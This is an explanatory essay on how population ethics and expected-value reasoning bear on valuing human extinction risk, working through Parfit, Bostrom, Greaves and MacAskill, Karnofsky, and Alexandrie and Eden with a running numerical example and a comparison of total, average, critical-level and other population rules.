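# Valuing existential catastrophe: population ethics, expected value and acceptable risk

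## What must be settled before an extinction risk can be valued

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Human extinction is the clearest example. To judge a decision that raises or lowers the chance of such an event, we have to say how bad the catastrophe would be, what we are comparing it with, and how large a benefit could make up for a given chance of it. Most of the tools for this come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and decision theory, which deals with choices whose results are uncertain.

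At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99 per cent war or between that war and extinction. He thought most people would choose the first difference, but he believed the second was very much greater.

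Counting deaths alone supports the majority view that the step from peace to a war that kills 99 per cent of people is worse than the further step to extinction. Out of ten billion people, the first step kills 9.9 billion and the second kills another 100 million. Parfit thought the second step was worse because extinction would also prevent all later civilisation. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if some people survive and rebuild, almost all of civilised history may still lie ahead.

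Parfit expected two groups to accept his verdict for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would regret the loss of achievements in science and art, and of progress towards a just world, that only later centuries could bring. The two groups might still put different figures on the loss, and a decision about risk requires a figure.

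Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public, with 80 per cent dead instead of 99. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23 per cent of the British and 19 per cent of the Americans judged the step from 80 per cent dead to extinction greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead. Most disagreed with Parfit, as he had predicted. The shares who judged extinction the greater step rose to 50 and 39 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 and 67 per cent when participants read that survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The text they read also emphasised the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture, so it was partly persuasive. Even so, much of the disagreement with Parfit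 seems to come from what people assume about the future.

### What a valuation needs

Valuing an extinction risk requires a description of the possible futures, a probability for each, a population rule (a rule for ranking outcomes that differ in who exists and how many exist), and a rule for evaluating gambles.

The futures being compared need to be described carefully. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible worlds that share our actual past and differ in whether humans die out by some chosen date, so whether human history has been worth it so far is a separate question. The alternative to extinction also has to be chosen with care. If a young woman steps in front of a bus and dies, we could compare her death with a future in which the same crash left her with injuries that killed her a few weeks later. That comparison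 absurdly implies that her death deprived her of almost nothing. The sensible comparison is with a future in which the crash never happened. Similarly, the alternative to extinction by pandemic is a world without that pandemic, not one in which a few survivors linger for a year.

Valuing an extinction risk requires separate probabilities for extinction, for survival in which humanity does well, and for survival in which it does terribly. It also requires empirical estimates of how many lives each future might hold, which differ enormously.

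Ordinary moral thinking is not enough to settle the population rule. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, distinguishes rankings of outcomes that contain exactly the same people from rankings of outcomes that do not. With a fixed population, total and average welfare give the same ranking, because dividing every total by the same number does not change their order. When the number of people changes, the rankings can differ. Adding ten people at welfare 1 to ten people at welfare 2 raises the total from 20 to 30 but lowers the average from 2 to 1.5. Extinction drastically changes the number of people, so agreement about fixed populations does not settle how to value it.

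Greaves contrasts two attitudes to extinction that follow from different population rules. On the view she labels "dismissive", extinction is bad because of the pain and suffering it involves, and the lives that never begin add nothing to the loss, since nobody is there to be a victim. On the "serious" view, those missing lives are also an astronomical loss. She illustrates this with a loss 100,000 times as great as the value of improving all lives by 10 per cent for a century. Measured by total welfare, that equals about a million years of life at today's scale. She favours the serious view because attempts to make the dismissive view precise lead to absurdities, though she presents this as arguable.

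We also need a rule for choosing between gambles. The best-known rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest sum, which is called its expected value. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example, in which a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain because it saves 100 lives in expectation. Mogensen treats the need for some rule of this kind as uncontroversial but leaves open whether expected value is the right one. Rival rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

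### Welfare, value and utility

Valuing an extinction risk involves three quantities that writers often call by the same word. Welfare is how good a life is for the person who lives it, with zero for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Value is how good an outcome is overall. A population rule is a way to calculate that value from the welfare of many people, though some people would also count other goods, such as the art and science Parfit mentions. Utility, in decision theory, is a number that represents preferences between gambles.

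Confusion over the word "utility" is old. In *Utility*, Broome (1991) notes that Jeremy Bentham used it to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists later used it both for a person's wellbeing and for any set of numbers that represents her preferences. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that many moral philosophers have since adopted this ambiguous usage, and asks them to stop.

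The way decision theorists construct utility shows how little it has to do with welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We look for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that you find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can choose any zero and unit, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if they are 1 and 5. The ratio between gaps doesn't change, so the distance from Bangkok to Cardiff is always a quarter of the distance from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

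This procedure doesn't measure how much you would enjoy Bangkok. The numbers are the same whether you demanded a three-quarters chance because Bangkok would be nearly as pleasant as Cardiff or because you dislike gambling.

Broome calls the assumption that utility measures wellbeing "Bernoulli's Hypothesis", after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. If it holds, one unit of benefit for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this unattractive, since the certain benefit may quite plausibly be better. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951. If every utility is squared, someone who maximised expected utility on the original scale now maximises the expected square root of utility on the new one. Expected utility theory therefore gives neither scale a special ethical standing.

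The opposing view, that utility measures the amount of wellbeing, has serious support from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that expected utility theory governs both what is better for each person and what is better overall, and that an option is better overall whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. It follows that overall value is a sum of individual utilities, so the same utilities used to evaluate one person's gambles also determine trade-offs between people. Broome grants that this makes it much more plausible that utility measures wellbeing, but he adds that people who give priority to the worse off can reject that conclusion if they offer another account of how to measure wellbeing. His statement of the theorem also keeps the number of people constant, so it does not by itself cover comparisons between a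 future with people and one without.

These distinctions guard against two mistakes in reasoning about extinction. One is to argue that, because rational people maximise expected utility, they must maximise expected moral value. Mogensen points out that this would follow only if utility increased linearly with value, and that on the usual reading of the theory we cannot establish this without first looking at preferences over gambles. Two people can agree on the value of every possible future and still disagree about which risks are worth taking, without either of them miscalculating. The other mistake is to infer that an outcome in which nobody exists has zero utility because it contains no welfare. Utility, unlike welfare, has no meaningful zero, so this inference relies on an ethical view about how an outcome without people compares with the others.

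### A running example

One case with made-up round numbers is enough to make the argument. In every version, the ten billion (10¹⁰) people now alive live out their lives at welfare 1. The versions differ in what happens after they die.

| Future | Lives added | Welfare of each added life | Total welfare added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | – | 0 |
| Stagnant | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Expanding | 10²⁴ | 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

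The stagnant future contains 10¹⁴ lives, at roughly today's population and level of welfare. That many lives would take a million years if ten billion people were alive at a time and each lived for a century. The expanding future contains ten billion times as many lives, each twice as good. The empty future contains no further people.

Nobody in this example dies early, as the victims in Parfit's wars do, so the comparison isolates the loss of the future. Schubert and colleagues tested a similar case, a disaster that left people unable to have children. In Britain, the share of people who judged the step to extinction to be the greater one doubled to 47 per cent. In the United States it rose only to 29 per cent, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

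Suppose there are two courses of action. The safe course is certain to lead to the stagnant future. The risky course leads to the empty future with probability p and to the expanding future with probability 1 − p. What is the highest value of p at which the risky course is at least as good as the safe one?

Write U for the utility of a future. The risky course has an expected utility of

p × U(empty) + (1 − p) × U(expanding).

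Set this equal to U(stagnant), the utility of the safe course, and solve for p. The answer is the break-even probability:

**p\* = (U(expanding) − U(stagnant)) / (U(expanding) − U(empty))**

The numerator is the prize, the amount by which the risky course beats the safe one if all goes well. The denominator is the difference in value between the best future and the worst, which equals the prize plus the stake. The stake is the value lost by getting the empty future instead of the stagnant one. The risky course is better if the risk of extinction is below p\*, and the safe course is better if it is above. A large prize raises p\* towards 1, and a large stake lowers it towards 0.

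The stagnant future, like Bangkok in the holiday lottery, lies between a better option and a worse one. The traveller who needs a three-quarters chance of Cardiff has a break-even probability of one quarter. The formula needs no richer notion than utility because p\* is a ratio of gaps between utilities, and a utility scale fixes exactly those ratios.

For a first answer, adopt the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, and let utility equal that sum. The ten billion people now alive appear in all three futures and cancel out. Then

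p\* = (2 × 10²⁴ − 10¹⁴) / (2 × 10²⁴) = 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The risky course is worth taking unless its chance of success is below one in 20 billion. Few people would accept that conclusion. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of its premises: the stipulated numbers of lives, the total view, the assumption that utility is linear in value, or expected utility theory.

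### Where the empty future sits

The value of p\* depends only on the gaps between the three utilities, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change it. If the expanding future has a utility of 100, the stagnant future 90 and the empty future 0, p\* is 10 per cent, and it is still 10 per cent if 1,000 is added to each. Changing only the empty future's utility does change p\*, which falls to 1 per cent if that utility is −900 and rises to 50 per cent if it is 80. If someone ranks the empty future above the stagnant one, at 95 for example, p\* is greater than 1, which means that the risky course is better however likely it is to fail.

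Where to place the empty future relative to the other two is therefore an ethical choice, and people make it differently. In two American surveys and one Chinese one, Coleman and colleagues found that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants thought human extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21 and 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten called it good. Most participants had a painful catastrophe in mind, so their answers combine judgements about an empty world and about how it came to be empty.

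The example leaves out three things. The first is everyone who has already died. They make no difference on the total view, because the past is the same in every future and cancels out when we compare them. But Greaves notes that an average has to include everyone who ever lives, so the welfare of ancient Egyptians would affect whether a new life today makes the world better.

The example also assumes that none of the three futures contains animals or other nonhuman minds. Human extinction could easily leave animals behind. Mogensen observes that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to wipe out species distantly related to us, and animals might then survive for a billion years or more, until the brightening sun boils away the seas. If their welfare counts, a world without people may be much better or worse than a world with no minds at all.

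The final assumption is that the safe course carries no risk, but no such course exists today. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 6 per cent. If the empty future ranks below the stagnant one, any risk on the safe course lowers its expected utility, which raises the chance of catastrophe at which the two courses have equal expected utility.

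## Counting expected lives

A simple way to value a cut in extinction risk is to count the expected lives it adds, with each life worth one unit. If extinction would prevent N future lives and a policy lowers the chance of extinction by d, the policy adds N × d expected lives. N may be so large that N × d is large even when d is tiny.

### From a small probability to a large number

The best-known versions of this calculation come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he assumed that our descendants could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that it contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean roughly 10¹⁴ fewer lives. If minds could also run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹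 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

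Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he used a far more modest future, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He then supposed that we could reduce the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, and

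10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

The expected gain is a hundred million lives.

Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that the calculation works only if the reduction is absolute, for example from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent. A relative reduction of the same size, which removes 10⁻⁸ of a 10 per cent risk, would add only a tenth as many lives. The reduction must also apply to the chance of losing the whole billion years, which Thorstad argues is much harder to achieve than it sounds when new risks arise in every century.

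In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the lives gained per dollar from insecticide-treated bednets, a good way to help people alive today, with those gained from searching the sky for dangerous asteroids. Bednets save a life for about $4,000 on average, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, $1.2 billion of asteroid detection would lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion, and the future holds 10²⁴ lives in expectation. The programme would then add about 3.3 × 10¹² expected lives, or roughly 300,000 for each $100.

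That result depends heavily on the figure of 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios range from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. If biological humans settle it instead, there would be 10³⁶ lives. The largest scenarios dominate any average across this range. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. With 10¹⁴ expected lives, $100 spent on asteroid detection would add about 0.00003 lives, and spending it on bednets would be nearly a thousand times better. The two are equally good at about 10¹⁷ expected lives, so the case for asteroid detection depends on either a very long future on Earth or some chance of a much larger population.

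The size of the risk is also uncertain. The asteroid figures draw on Newberry's report *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, which gives one estimate in which impacts could cause extinction and another in which they could kill vast numbers of people but not everyone. In the second case, the calculation excludes nearly all of the 10²⁴ lives unless the disaster has lasting effects on the survivors.

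### What the count takes for granted

Multiplying lives by probabilities requires several ethical assumptions. One is that each life counts the same however many others there are, so the ten-trillionth life adds as much as the tenth. This assumption does not hold under some population rules.

The calculation also assumes that future lives are good on balance. If the average future life were instead bad to the same degree, Bostrom's hundred million extra lives would be an equally large harm, and we should avoid reducing extinction risk.

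The sum also uses probabilities without adjustment. A 1 in 300 billion chance of saving 300 billion lives counts as much as saving one life for certain. Greaves and MacAskill think their case still holds if most of their ethical assumptions are changed, including the total view, but they say it may depend on treating very small probabilities this way.

Finally, comparing asteroid detection with bednets puts creating a new life on the same scale as saving an existing one. Many people object to this step more than to any other.

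### Is creating a life like saving one?

Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, argues both sides of this question in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself.

The utilitarian supposes that 10¹⁸ people will live if humanity avoids extinction for long enough, and gives this a 1 per cent chance, which makes 10¹⁶ expected lives. Reducing extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 100 million lives, as in Bostrom's example. Someone who works on today's problems with great success might prevent 10,000 early deaths. The utilitarian says that choosing that work instead means counting people alive now more than 10,000 times as heavily as future people.

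The non-utilitarian replies that raising the odds of someone's existence doesn't benefit that person, so he isn't ranking some people below others. He thinks it is good to improve the lives of people who are going to exist, but neutral to add more people with reasonably good lives.

That position is hard to hold on to. The utilitarian first points out that a policy on climate change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it produces entirely different people. Caring about the climate of the next century already means wanting better-off people to exist in place of worse-off ones. He then describes three worlds:

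- In world A, five billion people have lives at 8 out of 10.
- In world B, five billion have lives at 8.1, and another five billion have lives at 7.
- In world C, ten billion people have lives at 8.

B seems better than A, because the original five billion gain and the newcomers have decent lives. C seems better than B, because half the people lose a little and the other half gain a lot. So C is better than A, even though C is just A with twice as many people. The non-utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by saying that adding people is bad, but then extinction would be very good, which he doesn't believe.

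The utilitarian also raises the case of miserable lives. The non-utilitarian agrees that preventing a dystopia full of people who wish they had never been born would be enormously valuable. But if bad lives count against a future and good lives count for nothing, a birth can make the future worse but never better. Suppose humanity's survival has a 99 per cent chance of leading to a flourishing civilisation and a 1 per cent chance of leading to an equally large dystopia. Anyone who still wants humanity to survive must think the flourishing civilisation is at least about 1 per cent as good as the dystopia is bad.

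A strong non-utilitarian reply is that, if good lives can always make up for bad ones, 10¹⁸ people in agony plus enough barely decent lives would be better than 10¹⁸ happy people. The utilitarian accepts this because every known population rule has some implication that is just as strange. The non-utilitarian finds this hard to answer but not very convincing. He says he can go on preventing deaths and improving schools without a complete theory of population.

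The utilitarian's arguments give good reason to think that creating a happy life has some value, but none of them shows that it has as much value as preventing a death. Still, a fixed discount of any ordinary size makes little difference when the estimated number of created lives is so large. If creating a life is worth only a thousandth as much as saving one, Karnofsky's 100 million lives count as 100,000, which is still ten times the 10,000 deaths prevented. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid estimate would fall level with bednets only if a created life were worth less than one twelve-millionth of a saved one.

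To resist the conclusions drawn from counting expected lives, one has to either give new lives no positive value or let the value of each life shrink as their number grows. The non-utilitarian considers the second option, suggesting that extra lives may matter less beyond some point. That option gives up the assumption that each life counts the same however many others there are.

Karnofsky himself ends up between the two. If these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk and he had $1 billion to give away, he would spend a good part of it on that cause, but probably less than half. He also thinks that some extinction risks, including those from advanced AI, are large and neglected enough to deserve attention even on much smaller estimates of the number of people affected.

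### Counting lives in the running example

In the running example, the empty future adds no lives, the stagnant future adds 10¹⁴ and the expanding future adds 10²⁴. If we count lives and ignore how good they are, the break-even probability is

p\* = (10²⁴ − 10¹⁴) / 10²⁴ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

The risky course is worth taking unless its chance of success is below one in 10 billion. On the total view, the threshold is one in 20 billion, because that view also counts the higher welfare of the expanding future.

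Bostrom used this kind of arithmetic to argue for caution, but here it favours an almost suicidal gamble. The results differ because caution only slightly delays expansion into space in Bostrom's argument, whereas the safe course in the running example rules it out for good. If the safe course only postponed expansion by a few thousand years, counting lives would favour waiting.

The dispute between Karnofsky's two selves doesn't change this answer. Everyone now alive lives out a full life in all three futures, so the choice only affects lives that have yet to begin. If creating each of those lives is worth a thousandth as much as saving a life, what we could gain and what we could lose shrink by the same factor, and p\* doesn't change. The value of creating a life relative to saving one matters when we weigh asteroid detection against bednets, but it can't settle a choice between a stagnant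 and an expanding future unless creating good lives has no value.

### When the survivors do not recover

Bostrom, like Parfit, treats extinction as a special kind of loss because he assumes that the survivors of a smaller catastrophe would probably recover. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives and that most of those lives lie in the far future, but they question whether models of population growth support the assumption about recovery.

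Alexandrie and Eden compare two objectives. Policymakers want to maximise the expected number of current lives. A longtermist, who gives equal weight to every generation, wants to maximise the expected number of current and future lives. Alexandrie and Eden measure each objective as a share of its value without a catastrophe, so extinction reduces both from 1 to 0. A disaster that kills a quarter of the population reduces the policymakers' figure to 0.75. Its effect on the longtermist's figure depends on what the survivors do.

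Suppose policymakers divide a fixed budget among several risks. They fund the cheapest opportunities first and shift money between risks until the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good. Let s be the share of people alive today whom a catastrophe would kill, and r the reduction in its probability that one more dollar would buy. At this optimum, r × s equals the same constant k for every risk, so r = k/s.

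Now a longtermist has a small sum to add. If the catastrophe would eliminate a share l of all current and future lives, she values an extra dollar spent on preventing it at r × l, which equals k × l/s. Since k is the same for every risk, she should choose the risk with the highest l/s, which Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio.

For extinction both shares are 1, so the ratio is 1. Policymakers regard a disaster that kills 10 per cent of people as a tenth as bad as extinction, so at their optimum another dollar reduces its probability by ten times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction. If the population never makes up the loss, l is also 10 per cent and the ratio is again 1, because the longtermist gets ten times the reduction in the probability of a loss a tenth as large. Preventing extinction does more good per dollar for the longtermist only if humanity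 at least partly recovers from smaller disasters, because l is then smaller than s.

Whether it does depends on how many children the survivors have. The table shows what three models imply if half of humanity dies while land, buildings and machines survive.

| Model | What determines family size | Long-run population | Long-term value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Customs about the ideal family | Half of what it would have been | 1 |
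| Malthusian | Income, with natural resources as the limit | Returns to the limit | Below 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Parents' wealth and the cost of raising children | Less than half of what it would have been | Above 1 |

With half the workers gone, each survivor has twice as much land and machinery, so wages and average wealth rise. Living standards seem to have risen this way in Europe after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much. In the Malthusian model, people have more children as they get richer, and the population grows until resources run short again.

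The model by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker has no fixed limit on resources. Higher wages let parents afford more children, but also increase the income they lose by taking time away from work. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from losses of less than about 13 per cent, while the shortfall from larger losses grows over time. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill around 35 per cent of the population. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this result shows only that some disasters short of extinction could have a ratio above 1.

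Their firmer result concerns disasters that destroy capital as well as people. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital stock. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same. Parents in these models respond to their own circumstances, not to the size of the world economy, so they have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population stays at half what it would have been without the war, and the ratio is 1. The result assumes that halving all inputs halves output and that a smaller population doesn't slow technological progress. It suggests that a war or an asteroid could have quite different long-run effects from a pandemic that kills the same number of people but leaves capital intact.

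Alexandrie and Eden combine bednets with investment to show that money could buy something of this kind. Saving a life costs about $5,000. Keeping the amount of capital per person constant takes another $40,000, which has to go to the people whose lives the nets save. If the extra people permanently raise the population in proportion, and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. That is more than a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 2 × 10⁸ for preventing pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the estimate literally, because it assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely. They conclude that other projects may match extinction prevention, which could still be as valuable as its advocates claim.

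The framework also assumes that governments already spend enough on extinction risks by the standard of current lives. If they don't, an extra dollar spent on those risks achieves more than the ratio implies. Spending is also hard to divide between extinction risks and lesser ones, because better disease surveillance, for example, lowers the chance of both mild and catastrophic pandemics.

### The reply from resource limits

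The main reply to Alexandrie and Eden is that resources may one day limit population again. Economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, which has fallen as incomes have risen. But groups with large families might make up a growing share of humanity, or artificial intelligence might supply so much machine labour that energy or land becomes the constraint. A population that lost half its members would then grow back, so only extinction would reduce it permanently.

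Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups will bring this about. Their birth rates are falling too, children only partly take on their parents' norms, and such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the population. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future lives in place of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ adds 300 expected future lives instead of 100 million.

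But the reply doesn't depend on a resource-limited future being likely. As Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge, such futures may contain so many lives that they account for most of the expected total. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future that fills up to a limit of 10²⁴ lives and a 99 per cent chance of one with 30 billion. Extinction then reduces the expected number of lives by about 10²². A disaster that halves the population reduces it by about 15 billion if the population recovers completely in the large future, which gives the disaster a long-term value ratio of about three in a trillion.

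This is also a problem for the bednet calculation. At today's population, 10²⁴ lives would take about 10¹⁶ years, roughly a thousand times as long as ordinary stars will keep forming. The calculation therefore assumes that the population will later be vastly larger and that its size will stay proportional to today's. If space or energy determines the later population's size instead, saving a life now makes almost no difference to it.

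Alexandrie and Eden answer that even in a Malthusian world, other efforts could rival extinction prevention by raising the limit on population. If farmland sets that limit, permanently losing a tenth of the farmland permanently lowers the population by a tenth. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie adds that none of the three models predicts recovery from a disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion.

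This is a reasonable answer if humanity stays on Earth, but a nuclear war would leave the stars intact. If humanity eventually spreads between galaxies, the size of its future depends on how many galaxies it can reach, and the expansion of the universe puts about two ten-billionths of that territory out of reach each year. At that rate, a war that set humanity back a thousand years would lose about one part in five million of the territory. Setting out one year earlier would save about 60 times as large a share of the future as the whole $1.2 billion asteroid programme. But nobody knows how much it would cost to gain a year, and Alexandrie and Eden note that earlier work generally finds preventing extinction much more cost-effective than speeding up expansion.

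## How population rules rank empty, stagnant and expanding futures

Counting expected lives assumes that each new life adds the same amount to the value of the future. That is true under only some population rules, and under others good new lives add no value at all. The rules even differ on whether the stagnant future in the running example is better than the empty one.

N is the number of people in an outcome, A is their average welfare and w is the welfare of one person. If we exclude everyone who has already died, N is 10¹⁰ in the empty future, about 10¹⁴ in the stagnant one and about 10²⁴ in the expanding one, and A is 1 in the first two and almost exactly 2 in the third. The table shows when each rule favours the risky course, still assuming that utility equals value.

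| Rule | Value of an outcome | Risky course is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Total | N × A | p is below 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Prioritarian | Sum of √w | p is below 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Critical level | N × (A − 1.5) | Always |
| Average | A | p is below 1 |
| Variable value | A × N/(N + 10¹³) | p is below 0.55 |
| Presentist | Total welfare of people alive now | Never (the courses tie) |

Several of these rules come in many versions, so the square root, the critical level of 1.5 and the figure of 10¹³ are only illustrations.

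### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The argument for the total view is that a good life is a good thing, and more of a good thing is better. On this view, a happy child makes the world better by as much as the child's welfare exceeds that of a neutral life, and extra welfare counts the same whether it goes to someone who already exists or to someone new. It therefore ranks the expanding future first in the running example because that future is so much larger.

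The main objection to the total view is a result that Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any world of people with excellent lives, the total view ranks higher some far larger world in which every life is barely worth living. Suppose 10²⁷ people could live at welfare 0.01. Their total welfare would be 10²⁵, five times that of the expanding future. On the total view, someone certain of the expanding future should then accept up to an 80 per cent chance of extinction to get this world instead.

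*Population Ethics*, a survey article, collects several replies to the repugnant conclusion. People are bad at grasping very large numbers and at adding up small amounts. They may imagine themselves as members of the populations they compare, and so favour the happier one. They may also picture lives that are in fact bad. Parfit's example was a life of nothing but muzak and potatoes, and some philosophers doubt that such a life would be worth living. A growing number of ethicists accept the conclusion.

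Parfit's "mere addition paradox" also leads to the repugnant conclusion, but without assuming the total view. It resembles Karnofsky's argument about three worlds, except that each round of adding people and evening out welfare leaves a larger, slightly less happy population. Enough rounds lead to a vast population with lives barely worth living. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, adds that every existing rule faces serious objections, and that this is no coincidence. Impossibility theorems prove that no rule can satisfy all the principles in certain attractive sets, so choosing a rule seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

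A total view can avoid the repugnant conclusion by measuring welfare differently. Mogensen describes a version in which each life has two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy and art and one for lower pleasures. The second score matters only when the first is tied, so no number of lives with only a little pleasure can outweigh one life with some of the higher goods. But if we apply this ordering to expected totals, even the tiniest chance of one more life with higher goods outweighs any guaranteed amount of lower pleasure.

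Prioritarians depart from the total view for a different reason. They think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, so they add up f(w), where f rises more slowly as welfare grows. If f is the square root, each life in the expanding future counts for 1.41 instead of 2, and the lowest acceptable chance of success rises from one in 20 billion to one in 14 billion. The repugnant conclusion gets easier to reach, because 1.4 × 10²⁵ lives at welfare 0.01 match the expanding future, while under the total view it takes 2 × 10²⁶. Prioritarians also regard a life at −1 as worse than a life at 1 is good, so they should judge any future that mixes good and bad lives more harshly.

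### Critical levels

A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount c from the welfare of each life and adds up the results. A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds c. The total view is the case where c is zero. Any c above the welfare of a life barely worth living blocks the repugnant conclusion. The subtraction also favours long lives over short ones. If c is 1.5, one long life at welfare 10 counts for 8.5, while two lives half as long, each at welfare 5, together count for 7.

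At that level each life in the stagnant future counts for −0.5, for a total of −5 × 10¹³. The expanding future counts for 5 × 10²³ and the empty future for 0, so p\* is 1 + 10⁻¹⁰. The risky course is better even if it is certain to end in extinction, because the empty future ranks above the stagnant one.

Defenders of critical levels don't have to accept this. A level of 1.5 implies that a typical life today makes the world worse, and a much lower level is enough to block the repugnant conclusion. With c at 0.1, p\* is 1 − 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, almost the same as on the total view. The stagnant and empty futures tie when c is 1. When c is above 2, the expanding future is by far the worst of the three. At 2.5, the risky course is better only if its chance of avoiding extinction is below 3 in 10 billion.

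The standard objection is that a positive critical level can make adding good lives worse than adding bad ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. With c at 1.5, adding 1,000 people at welfare −1 counts for −2,500, and adding 10,000 people at welfare 1 counts for −5,000. The rule therefore ranks creating 1,000 miserable people above creating 10,000 people who live as well as we do.

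A critical range is meant to avoid both conclusions. Adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. If the range runs from 0 to 1.5, the stagnant future is incomparable with the empty one. If one course counts as better only when it is better at every level in the range, the risky course is better up to the total view's threshold, and beyond that neither course is better. However, a world of excellent lives also becomes incomparable with a vast world of lives barely worth living, so we can no longer say that the first is better.

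With critical levels, it also matters what counts as one life. Mogensen considers the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that copies of scanned human brains will do most of the work, with many copies existing for only minutes or hours. Even a pleasant life that short probably falls below any critical level high enough to block the repugnant conclusion, in which case an expanding future of this kind would be a catastrophe.

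### Averages and diminishing value

Population size doesn't matter on the average view. This view avoids the repugnant conclusion because no increase in population can make up for a fall in average welfare. The empty and stagnant futures both average 1 and the expanding one averages 2, so the risky course has an expected average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p, which is above 1 whenever p is below 1. Someone who thinks population size doesn't matter should be willing to rank the empty and stagnant futures equally.

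The tie depends entirely on the assumed welfare levels. If people in the stagnant future had a welfare level of 1.1 instead of 1, p\* would fall to about 90 per cent, and at 1.5 it would be 50 per cent. On the total view, the same improvements would hardly change p\*, because the expanding future would still contain ten billion times as many lives.

Few moral philosophers accept the average view, mainly because of how it treats misery. It implies that creating a million people at −99 would improve a world whose only inhabitant suffers at −100. The view also has its own sadistic conclusion. If 1,000 people have welfare 10, adding ten people at −10 lowers the average to 9.8, while adding 1,000 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5, so the average view prefers adding the ten miserable lives. The public may find this less absurd than philosophers do. Mogensen reports that when he and his colleagues asked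 people to compare concrete populations, respondents tended to favour adding unhappy people if that raised the average. When asked in the abstract, respondents tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 4 meant neither good nor bad.

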